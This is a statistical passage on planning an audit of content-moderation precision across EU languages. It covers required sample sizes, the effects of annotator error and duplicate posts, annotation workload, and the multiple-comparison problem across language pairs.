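|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 432 |
| 85% and 80% | 902 |
| 75% and 70% | 1,247 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,561 |

An auditor who doesn't know the precision in advance could first judge 100 posts per language and use the result to choose the sample size. Raising the chance of detecting the gap from 80% to 90% would increase the required sample size from 432 to 578.

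The calculation assumes the annotators are always right. If they misjudge 5% of rule-breaking posts and 5% of harmless ones, the measured values become 90.5% and 86%. The gap shrinks to 4.5 points, and the auditor needs about 800 posts per language, nearly twice as many as before. Having two people judge each post is therefore worth the cost if it prevents most of these errors.

It also assumes that the posts are independent of each other. If 200 of the 432 Danish posts are copies of one message, those 200 contain little more information than a single post. The auditor should check for copies before deciding how many posts to judge.

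Adding 9,508 posts left up in each language would bring the audit to 19,880 posts. Judging each post twice, at 30 seconds per judgment, would take about 330 hours, not counting time spent resolving disagreements. More than 95% of those hours would go to looking for missed violations, so an auditor with little money could start with the removed posts alone.

Finally, the calculation covers one pair of languages, chosen in advance. The EU's 24 official languages form 276 pairs. An auditor who tested them all at the 5% level would find a significant gap in about 14 pairs even if precision were the same in every language. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm below 5% would require about 1,150 removed posts per language.
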